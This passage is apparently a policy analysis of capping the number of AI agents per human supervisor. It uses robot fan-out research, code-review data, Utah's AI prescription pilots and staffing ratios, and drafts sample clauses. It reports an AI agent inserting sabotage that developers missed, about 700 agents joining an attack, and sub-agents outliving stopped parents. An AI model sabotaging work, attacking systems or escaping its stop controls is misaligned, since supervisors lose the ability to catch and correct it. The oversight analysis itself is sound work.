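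Counting the decisions that need review comes closest to measuring what a supervisor does, but the count depends on who defines those decisions. If the insurer required approval only for claims above $5,000 instead of $1,000, the 24 reviews might fall to six, even though the agents would be paying the same claims. The insurer could also let the supervisor approve 50 claims with one click. To prevent this, the law would have to list which decisions need a person's review and require a separate record for each.

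A limit on money or people affected restricts how much harm an inattentive supervisor could allow, however many agents there are. Teaching hospitals' limit on the total number of patients a senior resident oversees works the same way. Payment records are also hard to falsify because recipients have their own. These limits work badly for software, where a one-line change may affect a million users or none. A limit on money also treats one $100,000 loan as equal to 1,000 refunds of $100, although the refunds may take far longer to check.

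Supervisor minutes measure the attention a cap is meant to protect, but an open page does not prove that anyone read it. Ten waits of 30 seconds are also unlikely to be worth as much as five uninterrupted minutes. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), most oversight tools assume that the user has time for a deliberate inspection, while people waiting for an agent are often idle only briefly and unpredictably.

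### How many machines one person can keep working

Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many machines one person can manage. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from neglect time, which is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and the attention it needs each time:

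Fan-out = neglect time ÷ attention time per machine + 1

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six. While one agent works, the supervisor spends four minutes on each of the other five and returns just as the first agent stops. The formula therefore assumes that the supervisor never rests and that no two agents need help at the same time.

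In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided attention into checking all the machines to choose which needs help, recalling what that machine was doing, working out a solution, and giving the instruction. The first two tasks take longer as the number of machines grows. If this adds one minute to the original four minutes of attention, fan-out falls to five. If it adds two, fan-out falls to about four.

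Waiting reduces the figure further. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a student presentation on earlier drone research, distinguishes three kinds of waiting: while the operator solves the drone's problem, while the operator is busy with other drones, and while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The formula includes only the time spent solving the problem.

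The table uses a standard queueing model to show how much difference a busy supervisor makes. The model still assumes that agents average 20 minutes of working alone and four minutes of needing attention, but both times now vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Agents | Average wait before the supervisor is free | Share of the supervisor's time in use | Average number working unattended |
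|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 minutes | 60% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 81% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 10.4 minutes | 93% | 4.6 |

Going from six agents to eight nearly doubles the wait and adds little more than half an agent's output. The supervisor also has almost no time left to look at agents that haven't asked for help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found larger reductions in experiments with simulated drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, they reported that including waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. The reduction was 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator only handled exceptions. Applied to a fan-out of six, these reductions would leave about two and four machines, respectively. Because the results are old and come from simulated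 drones, they are a warning about the formula, and the percentages can't be carried over to AI agents.

In Olsen and Wood's experiments, fan-out also depended strongly on the task and the machine's speed. People steered up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. With the most capable robots, they kept an average of 5.1 working in cluttered mazes and 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Making one of the simpler types five times as fast cut its fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots reached their next obstacle sooner. Similarly, if a new AI model worked twice as fast but needed help just as often per task, the neglect time in the example would fall to ten minutes and fan-out would fall from six to 3.5. A model that needed help less often could raise fan-out again. A cap based on last year's agents could therefore be too high or too low.

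Companies that test how long an agent can run alone will probably overestimate how many agents a person can supervise. Olsen and Wood made this mistake with robots when they measured neglect time, the time a robot can work without attention, before their experiments. During the experiments, people stepped in earlier because they saw trouble coming or distrusted the robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. It finds that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, and that the robot's ability sets only an upper limit on it.

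The formula has a more serious weakness as a basis for law, because it rewards careless supervision. If the supervisor spends one minute on each agent instead of four, fan-out rises from six to 21. Long and colleagues cite estimates that programming agents produce 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. An agent that wrote for the whole 20 minutes would produce at least 2,800 lines, which would take at least 70 minutes to read, and fan-out would then be only 1.3. In four minutes, a supervisor could read at most 160 lines, about 6% of that output.

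Agents also spend time running tests, and much of their code may not need close reading, so 1.3 is too low for most work. The gap between 1.3 and 21 comes entirely from how much attention each agent gets. A regulator who uses the formula has to decide how much attention is enough, because a cap based on what supervisors do now would allow for their shortcuts.

### What happens when people supervise several agents

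Most of the people Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. One had split small, separate jobs across 20 sessions. Another, with five or six running, was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent. Interviewees also reported missing requests for help, which left agents idle. They were experienced users who chose their own workload, so their habits suggest how many sessions are comfortable to run but not how many mistakes go uncaught.

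Long and colleagues then tested a dashboard that helps people plan parallel work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did short programming tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at their busiest. They also reported less switching between tasks, but no significant gain in their sense of control or success at redirecting agents. An employer could cite such a tool to justify a higher cap, but the experiment shows only that people got more done.

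Supervisors who have more time per agent won't necessarily use it to check the work. Long and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a programming agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. The experimenters attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review. A cap would help in such cases only if supervisors spent the extra time reading the agents' work.

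The best evidence on reviewing at scale comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before the team adopts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. The paper's main estimate of the increase linked to using AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

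The company's pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. For every 1,000 pull requests at the start, there were 3,100 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 110 to about 990.

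It isn't clear that this did harm. Over the same period, automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after an AI-written change. The company may have learned which changes needed no human reader. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, accidents in use and code that becomes hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and the company was unusually enthusiastic about it, so other companies might see a different effect.

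Open-source projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from people who ran fleets of agents. Agents do not explain the whole gap, because only about 50% of the same people's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

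None of these studies randomly assigned people to supervise different numbers of agents and then counted the errors they missed. Together they show that human review becomes less thorough as output grows, but they don't establish the number of agents at which supervision fails.

### A simple count or a measure of workload

The main argument for counting agents, as for any fixed ratio, is that a supervisor at the limit can refuse more work without proving that it is too hard. The agents' software could also enforce the limit by blocking additional agents. A workload limit leaves the supervisor in a weaker position, because the employer can always dispute how long a review should take.

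Unlike a nurse ratio, even a simple count of agents depends on records. These can be short, listing each agent's start and end times, who or what started it, and the person responsible. A workload measure also needs a record of every decision that reached the supervisor, what the supervisor opened before deciding, and how long each decision took.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, doubt that companies can keep such detailed records of everything. Logging every step its agents took would be impractically expensive for a bank, and several companies would hold different parts of the data. Someone with the right expertise would still have to review whatever automated checks flagged. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend less detailed logs, heavier monitoring where the stakes are high, and a shared format for records. They are writing about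 companies' own monitoring, but the cost matters just as much for a cap, and it favors a workload measure limited to a few consequential decisions.

Honest reporting is a harder problem than cost. The employer would normally define which decisions need review, estimate how long each review takes and keep the records, and low estimates would save it money on supervisors. Nursing unions raised the same concern about California hospitals' patient classification systems. A law could reduce the risk by setting the list of decisions and a minimum review time, but meeting the minimum would show only that the supervisor waited that long, not that they reviewed the decision.

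A simple count of agents would be easier to check but would often be a poor measure of the supervisor's workload. Six agents that reformat documents might need ten minutes of supervision a day, while the six in the insurance example need more than an hour of supervision every hour. A cap on agents would also encourage employers to buy faster agents that do more work each, because it would not limit the total work to be reviewed, just as a limit on pharmacy technicians does not limit how many prescriptions a pharmacist has to check.

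Because human review did not keep up as output grew, decisions per reviewer is the better unit where reliable records of decisions already exist, as they do at software companies. He et al. measured the doubling of reviewers' load from the company's history of pull requests, which already recorded who reviewed each change and whether they commented. Where no such records exist, a count of all running agents, including sub-agents, is cruder, but a regulator could enforce it.

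## Where the comparison with human staff holds and where it fails

The case for a cap on AI agents draws on rules written for people who look after patients or oversee other workers. The comparison works well for the supervisor, who is human in both cases, but less well for the workers, because agents differ from assistants and technicians in how they fail, how they change and who is responsible for them.

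### What carries over to agents

A supervisor has the same amount of attention whether the workers are people or programs. Patients did worse when their anesthesiologist covered more than three operations at once on average, and software reviewers checked a smaller share of code changes as their load grew.

Requests for help also overlap as often for a person overseeing five agents as for a physician covering five clinics by video, if the agents need help as often as the clinics do. But software can usually pause an agent at a decision until somebody answers, while a patient with a severe allergic reaction cannot wait. For many agents, overlapping requests therefore only cause delay. The exceptions are agents whose surroundings keep changing while they wait, such as those trading shares or steering a vehicle.

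Employers gain from assigning more staff or agents to each supervisor, and they may gain more with agents. A clinic that wants a ninth physician assistant has to find one and pay a salary, but a company can start a ninth agent in seconds. In Anthropic's demonstration with nine agents, each agent-hour cost about $22.50. If a supervisor costs $60 an hour, supervision adds $15 to each agent-hour at four agents per person and $6 at ten. Moving from four to ten would cut the total cost of an agent's work by about a quarter, even if the agents did not improve.

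### Existing rules for people who oversee machines

Regulators of driverless vehicles and drones have already had to decide how many machines one person may oversee, and few have set a number.

| Machines | What the person or company in charge does | Most machines per person |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in China (trial guidelines, December 2023) | Monitors them remotely, in areas the city government approves | 3 |
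| Autonomous vehicles in Germany (2021 law) | Approves manoeuvres when the vehicle asks, and can switch it off | No number |
| Vehicles with no driver on board in the UK (Automated Vehicles Act 2024) | Holds an operator's licence and answers for the journey | No number in the Act, which leaves the detail to regulations |
| Driverless test cars in California (rules as of 2025) | Stays in contact through a communication link | No number |
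| Small drones in the United States | Flies the drone | 1, unless the aviation regulator grants a waiver |

The strictest limit applies where a person flies the machine, and limits loosen or disappear where the machine steers itself. German law requires the vehicle to be able to stop safely on its own, so the supervisor can answer requests without watching the road continuously. An agent is in a similar position if it prepares a payment and waits for approval, but not if it has already sent the money. Agents are also harder to count than cars, because an agent can start other agents.

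### Physician review of AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewals come closer to an agents-per-supervisor cap, because a licensed professional reviews an AI system's decisions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the state requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it will not intervene.

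In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a 12-month pilot in which its AI questions patients and renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides physician review into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

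The plan resembles the graded supervision of medical residents, except that it sets the share of renewals physicians must check without limiting how many one physician may check. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 500 reviews, or about 42 hours' work at five minutes each. The company could assign them all to one physician, who could spend just 30 seconds on each.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only afterwards, asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) rejected the request, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. That reason will no longer apply when the pilot moves to later phases.

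After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Of every 100 requests in the first five months, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician usually thought the extra information unnecessary, so at least one of the two approved 97%. Physicians judged 31% of the referrals overcautious. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a check of every one.

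Utah's second pilot, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's terms, review loosens only after physicians have agreed with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine. Doctronic's 91%, or even its 97%, would miss the first threshold if both pilots measure agreement the same way.

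Such a high threshold may encourage reviewers to approve too readily. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians disagree among themselves about one renewal in eleven, the easiest way for reviewers to reach 98% is to approve almost everything. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had four pilots by October 2026, and the slides include a request for the board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

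### Copies, new versions and licences

The calculations about collisions assume that problems arise independently, which is mostly true for people. One patient's bleeding doesn't make the patient in the next room bleed. But copies of an AI model share the same training and often the same instructions, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all.

Suppose one person oversees ten agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any hour. If the faults are independent, two or more agents fail in the same hour about 0.4% of the time, and all ten almost never do. If every fault comes from a model that all ten share, all ten fail together in 1% of hours. The average number of faults is the same, but a supervisor who could have handled them one at a time has to handle ten at once. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part together in an attack on another company's systems.

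A lower cap would do little about shared faults. If the cap were five agents per person instead of ten, a second supervisor would face the other five agents' failures at the same moment. A shared backup supervisor makes video cover safer when calls are independent, but hardly helps if every supervisor needs the backup at once. A control that stops every copy of the agent would protect more people than a stricter ratio.

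Copying also helps regulators. An inspector who tests one copy of an agent learns about every copy of the same version with the same instructions and tools, whereas testing one pharmacy technician doesn't show whether the next is competent. But a new version can immediately make the agent's record of competence out of date.

In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, who studies health policy and law at Stanford, warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at first. Doctronic promises regular updates in its proposal, but its review plan has no step that returns an updated system to full review. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it overcautious. The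 tuned system would make different decisions from the one the physicians had checked.

Repeating the review for each model version would be slow. Even 1,250 reviews with no serious errors would be consistent with a true serious-error rate as high as about one in 400, at 95% confidence. A company that updates its model every few months might never build a long enough record to justify looser supervision. Utah's slides list checks for "model drift", a gradual change in how a system performs, among the approaches the state may adopt.

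Human assistants and technicians also answer for their own conduct, and can lose their jobs or the right to work. An agent has no licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the supervisor, the employer or the developer.

The Utah agreement moves responsibility towards the company. The state will not discipline a practitioner whose only role in an AI renewal is as the named prescriber, but patients can still sue Doctronic. In effect, Utah has legalised nominal supervision for the length of the pilot. This is more honest than pretending that the named practitioner controls each renewal, but it removes the threat of discipline, which makes engineers careful about what they seal. It is also uncertain how well lawsuits would replace that threat. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because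 few such claims have reached them.

Another of Utah's options is to license the AI itself, after an evaluation by the Food and Drug Administration and a "digital residency" under state monitoring. Withdrawing such a licence would stop every copy at once, which is a more complete sanction than any board can impose on a profession. But the threat of withdrawal would influence the agent's behaviour only through the company, since the agent has no career to protect.

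### Agents that outperform their supervisors, and AI that watches AI

Supervision ratios usually assume that supervisors know more than the people they supervise. For some tasks, supervisors no longer know more than the agents. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares results on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts answer about 65% correctly, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. If a supervisor as accurate as those experts overruled the model at every disagreement, the answers would get worse.

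However, exam questions favor the model because everything needed for the answer is in the question or in published science. A supervisor often has information that the agent lacks, such as what a client really wants or which payment a colleague has already cancelled. Human review is therefore probably more useful for checking that an agent is doing the right task than for checking its calculations.

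Some of Anthropic's engineers fear losing their skills, and that loss could weaken human review further. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots relying on faulty automation made errors about 55% of the time, even when they had the information to catch the fault. It proposes regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. A cap on agents would not provide that practice, although it might leave time for it.

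Other AI systems can share the work of monitoring agents. A hospital could hardly afford a second nurse to watch every nurse, but Doctronic plans to have a language model review every interaction with patients. This could justify a higher cap if the monitor makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of cases and the monitor catches 90% of each kind of error. Then 0.1% of cases contain an uncaught error. If the monitor instead misses half of the errors entirely, because it has the same weakness that caused them, and catches 90% of the rest, the figure is 0.55%. A company that wants a higher cap because of automated monitoring should therefore have to show which errors the monitor misses, as well as how many it catches.

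### What a cap would cost

Ratios for human staff can reduce access to care when staff are scarce. California hospitals cut beds after the nurse ratio took effect, and a limit on physician assistants per supervisor can stop a rural clinic from hiring. AI agents are not scarce in that sense, so a cap on them mainly makes output more expensive.

Critics of a cap would say its main fault is that it slows output, since a strict cap could prevent gains in medicine or engineering like those in Anthropic's demonstration. Supporters could answer that slowing output is the purpose, because work that nobody has time to check should cost more or wait. The dispute is about how much unchecked work is worth, which differs between a draft advertisement and a bank transfer.

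A cap can still cut access where agents provide a service that people lack. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. If each physician could oversee only a limited number of AI renewals, the service would depend on scarce staff, as care under a nurse ratio does. How much patients would lose is unclear, because the pilot's benefits are unproven. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, but also no robust evidence yet of benefits.

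### Whether regulators think human oversight can scale

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) is a discussion paper, not a statement of policy, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK regulators of competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications. It treats a human in the loop as one safeguard among several. The regulators still wanted human oversight of agents, but companies that responded to the DRCF's consultation said that monitoring every decision in a system of many agents was impractical, and suggested overseeing outputs and outcomes instead.

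According to the paper, a flaw in one agent can spread to others, which makes it harder to find who is responsible. The paper suggests that "transparency agents" might one day keep an audit trail of dealings between systems. But automated monitoring cannot replace people everywhere, because UK data protection law requires human involvement in certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The paper says this involvement must be more than a token.

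In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate capital markets, published a toolkit for supervising firms' use of AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding and notes that it covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. Shaping Tomorrow's commentary *After Human-in-the-Loop* reports that some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and that the toolkit records rising concern about control and accountability in such systems. The commentary also reports that American banking regulators have excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on checking models, though one of them still wants human oversight built into firms' workflows.

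Shaping Tomorrow goes further than its evidence when it concludes that regulators have conceded that human oversight cannot scale. Its bluntest quotations, that agents "challenged" the idea of a human in the loop and that traditional checks "wouldn't be sustainable", come from the Bank of England's meetings with the firms it regulates. The objections in the DRCF's paper also came from industry. These companies would save money if regulators asked for fewer human reviewers, but they may still be right about the volume of decisions.

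The DRCF proposes defining clear points at which an agent must stop and ask a person, and keeping the organisation responsible however autonomous the agent is. If these points are well chosen, they could reduce what the paper calls "consent fatigue", in which people tire of requests and begin to approve them automatically. But they determine which decisions reach a person and do not limit how many arrive in an hour, so a supervisor with enough agents could still end up approving requests without reading them.

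## Drafting a cap and testing it: a worked example

A cap has to leave supervisors enough time for the decisions that reach them, so a drafter can start from how many decisions arrive in an hour and how long each takes to review. The firm and figures in the example below are invented, and a real drafter would have to measure the actual figures.

### Working out the number

An online retailer uses AI agents to decide customers' refund requests. Each agent makes 30 decisions an hour. Software flags 5% of them as unusual, perhaps because the amount is large or the account is new, and picks another 2% at random as a check on the unflagged ones. A supervisor reviews both groups, which comes to 2.1 decisions an hour from each agent, or 6.3 minutes of work at three minutes each.

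Suppose 42 minutes of each hour are usable, after short rests, messages and switching between cases. Dividing 42 by 6.3 gives 6.7, so one supervisor can oversee six agents. In general:

Cap = usable minutes ÷ (decisions per agent per hour × share reviewed × minutes per review), rounded down

With 20 agents, the supervisor would have to review 42 decisions every hour, with one minute for each. The supervisor would probably skim. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. If a new model made the agents four times as fast, each agent would need 25.2 minutes of review an hour and the cap would fall to one.

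The result also depends on how much checking the drafter wants. The closest human precedent is the American limit on how many Pap smears a laboratory screener may examine under a microscope for signs of cervical cancer. The federal regulation, *Laboratory Requirements*, allows each screener at most 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which averages 4.8 minutes per slide at the maximum pace. Someone must also recheck at least 10% of the cases first judged negative. If the retailer sampled 10% of decisions instead of 2%, each agent would need 13.5 minutes of review an hour and the cap would be three.

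### The draft clauses

> 1\. The limit counts every running copy of an AI agent that can grant or refuse a customer money or credit, whoever or whatever started it. It applies to a supervisor's total across all employers.

This clause follows Medicare's count of an anesthesiologist's overlapping operations, which includes patients with other insurance. The Pap smear limit similarly covers every laboratory where a person works. Without such wording, a firm could count one lead agent but not the 20 agents under it, or two firms could name the same supervisor for the same hour.

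> 2\. A supervisor may oversee at most six agents. The firm must recalculate this limit every three months, and before it uses a new model version or changes its flagging rules. A lower result applies at once, and a higher one applies only under clause 6. A review counts in full, no matter how much of it software prepared.

Laboratories must reassess each screener's limit at least every six months. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) shortens the interval to three months during a screener's first year with a semi-automated device. The retailer's agents change at least as much as a laboratory's equipment, so a fixed cap would soon be out of date.

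The last sentence of the clause avoids a dispute that laboratories had for years. From 2003, new devices picked out the parts of a slide that a screener should look at, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed up to 200 slides a day with the first of them. But inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide that the screener then examined in full. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, reports that regulators settled on counting a slide as half if the screener looked only at the parts the device selected, and as one and a half if a full examination followed.

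> 3\. The supervisor must personally decide every flagged or sampled case, one at a time, before the firm pays or refuses the customer. The supervisor must have the agent's steps and the customer's messages in view.

Like Medicare's list of tasks for anesthesiologists, this clause prevents a supervisor from overseeing work without taking part in it. The Pap smear rule also requires the recheck to finish before the laboratory reports the result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has no meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. It adds that a step that only reads information may need no interruption. The supervisor needs to see the agent's steps because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

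> 4\. While agents are running, their supervisor must be on duty, able to see their work live and able to stop them within a minute. Stopping an agent must also stop every agent it started.

This clause is modelled on Medicare's rule on supervision by video, which Venable explains requires the supervisor to be able to see and hear the service and intervene immediately. The clause guards against supervision in name only. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Even a working stop button cannot recover money already paid, which is another reason for clause 3 to hold payments until review.

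> 5\. During any break longer than five minutes, the firm must pause the supervisor's agents or hand them to another supervisor who stays within the limit.

This is California's rule on nurses' meal breaks, with an exception for short absences. Infection Control Today's *California State Health Director Announces Proposed Changes to Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Regulations* reports that, on a strict reading, the California rule required a nurse to hand over all patients even for a restroom break or a phone call. The retailer's 42 usable minutes already allow for short absences. Pausing six agents over a half-hour lunch delays 90 decisions. If they kept running, about six reviews, or 19 minutes' work, would be waiting afterwards, and with about four spare minutes an hour, the supervisor would need four and a half hours to catch up.

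> 6\. A new supervisor may oversee three agents. The firm may raise a supervisor's limit to six, then eight, then ten, if at each stage the supervisor catches at least 57 of 60 planted errors over three months. The firm must notify the regulator of each increase above six. The limit returns to six after a new model version.

The clause borrows from the supervision of medical residents and from New York's Pap smear rules. A New York laboratory director may raise a screener's limit from 80 slides a day to as many as 96, based on experience, documented accuracy and proficiency tests. The director must notify the state. The clause is meant to stop firms from raising limits for seniority or convenience. The formula allows at most ten agents if reviews take two minutes. The test is modest, because a supervisor who catches 57 of 60 errors could still be missing one in eight (at 95% confidence).

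> 7\. Software that the supervisor cannot alter must record when each agent ran, what started it, who supervised it, every decision, the flagging rules in force, and the time, evidence viewed and outcome of each review. The software must prevent an agent from starting if that would exceed the limit. The firm must keep the records for three years.

California hospitals must record which nurse had which patients, and laboratories must record each person's slides and hours. But Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a screener going too fast. The laboratories' forms made the daily total easy to check, but working out the hourly rate took a calculator. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they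 catch. They want the system to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers if the load exceeds reviewers' capacity.

> 8\. Each day above the limit is a separate violation. The firm must pay a fine, and a different supervisor must repeat that day's reviews. The firm may not punish a supervisor for refusing agents above the limit. An executive who knowingly provides too few supervisors is personally liable.

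California now counts each day a hospital breaches its nurse ratios as a separate violation. The requirement to repeat the work comes from laboratories, which must re-examine every slide from a day on which a screener exceeded the limit. Suppose the retailer gives one supervisor 20 agents for an eight-hour day. It saves the pay for three other supervisors' shifts, or 24 hours in total. Repeating the day's 336 reviews takes 1,008 minutes, or 24 hours at 42 usable minutes an hour. The repeat reviews would cancel the saving only if the regulator caught every breach, so the clause also needs a fine. The protection for supervisors against pressure to accept more agents follows one proposed for California pharmacists in 2025.

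> 9\. The regulator may suspend the limit for up to 48 hours if the firm could neither foresee nor control the shortage, has called in its reserve supervisors, and shows that pausing its agents would harm customers more than suspending the limit would.

The wording comes from California's exemption for nurse ratios. The California Department of Public Health's *Nurse-to-Patient Ratios Penalties and Clarification on Unpredictable Situations Affecting Staffing Levels* (2023) explains that absences during flu season are normally predictable and do not excuse a breach. For the same reason, the retailer could not claim an emergency every January, when people return Christmas presents. A sudden product recall might qualify, but most refunds can wait a day, so waivers should be rare.

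### Six likely responses, and the records that would reveal them

The retailer could replace its agents with fewer, faster ones. Six agents that each did the work of four would make 720 decisions an hour, leaving 50 seconds for each review. Clause 2 would then cut the cap to one agent, provided the retailer recalculated it honestly. The regulator could see the rise in decisions per agent in the agents' logs and check it independently against the bank's record of refunds paid.

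**Naming a supervisor who does not review the cases.** With six agents, the review log should show about 38 minutes of review an hour. A supervisor who clears an hour's cases in five minutes spends 24 seconds on each. Supervisors could make the log look right by leaving each case open for three minutes, but those who approve everything would still miss every planted error and never overrule an agent. An inspector could also ask the supervisor to explain a few decisions, as California's engineering board can.

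If the software flagged 1% of decisions instead of 5%, each agent would need 2.7 minutes of review an hour, and the formula would allow 15 agents per supervisor. Clause 2 stops the cap from rising automatically, but the firm could still leave most unusual refunds unreviewed by lowering the flag rate.

Federal prosecutors said in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that U.S. Bank similarly limited the number of alerts its money-laundering software could raise, based on the size of its staff, from 2009 to 2014. The bank tested some transactions just outside the limits and regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities, and sometimes as many as 80%. It then stopped the tests. When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions, it found 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

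The bank's parent company agreed to a $528 million penalty. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, found that two subordinates had warned the responsible executive about the caps. It fined him $450,000, according to RegReport's *FinCEN sets $450,000 fine against former U.S. Bank executive over BSA/AML failings* (2020).

At the retailer, the random sample serves the same purpose as the bank's abandoned tests, so the law has to make it compulsory. If a quarter of the decisions that lost their flag were wrong, those errors would make up 1% of all decisions. One supervisor's six agents make 28,800 decisions in a 20-day month, so the 576 sampled would include about six of these errors, up from almost none. The log of flagging rules would record when the change happened.

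**Hiring cheaper supervisors.** The three-minute estimate assumes a competent reviewer. A firm that replaced experienced staff with untrained ones could keep the same ratio while catching fewer errors. California reduced this risk in nursing by limiting vocational nurses to half the licensed staff on most wards. Clause 6 starts newcomers at three agents, which removes much of the saving. A warning sign would be supervisors catching a smaller share of planted errors as staff turnover rises.

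**Moving work to uncovered tasks.** The retailer could offer vouchers or "goodwill payments" instead of refunds. U.S. Bank left a similar gap until July 2014, when it was still processing non-customers' money transfers without running them through its monitoring software. Clause 1 covers any decision to grant or refuse money or credit, but a firm might still argue that free delivery is neither. The firm's accounts would show such a shift as a fall in refunds and a similar rise in some other benefit to customers.

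**Lobbying to raise the number.** Industry warnings about cost are sometimes right, which makes them hard for a regulator to judge. Watkins and Stone (2026), in *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals*, report that the state delayed the rules by four months after hospitals warned that more than 800 beds would close. In the first week after the rules took effect, psychiatric hospitals in at least four counties closed beds, and those counties lost an average of 15% of their psychiatric hospital beds. Other claims are harder to check. When California's health director proposed loosening the general hospital ratios, the announcement listed 11 hospitals that had blamed the ratios for the closure of the hospital or a unit, but each closure could have had other causes.

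A higher maximum can also become the normal limit. In August 2026, New York proposed raising its Pap smear limit from 80 slides to 100 for all screeners and abolishing the exception that required evidence of accuracy. Each screener's own limit would still depend on performance, but Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of screeners under the federal limit of 100 had the maximum. The regulator should therefore require firms that want a higher number to publish planted-error results at the current and proposed loads, and customers' waiting times for refunds. A request without those figures would suggest that the firm wants to save money and has no evidence that supervisors can cope.

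### Three alternatives for the same firm

A legislature could instead limit each supervisor to a flat six agents, or to a set rate of consequential actions, such as 180 refund decisions an hour. The table shows the most decisions each rule allows per supervisor per hour, and the time available for each review.

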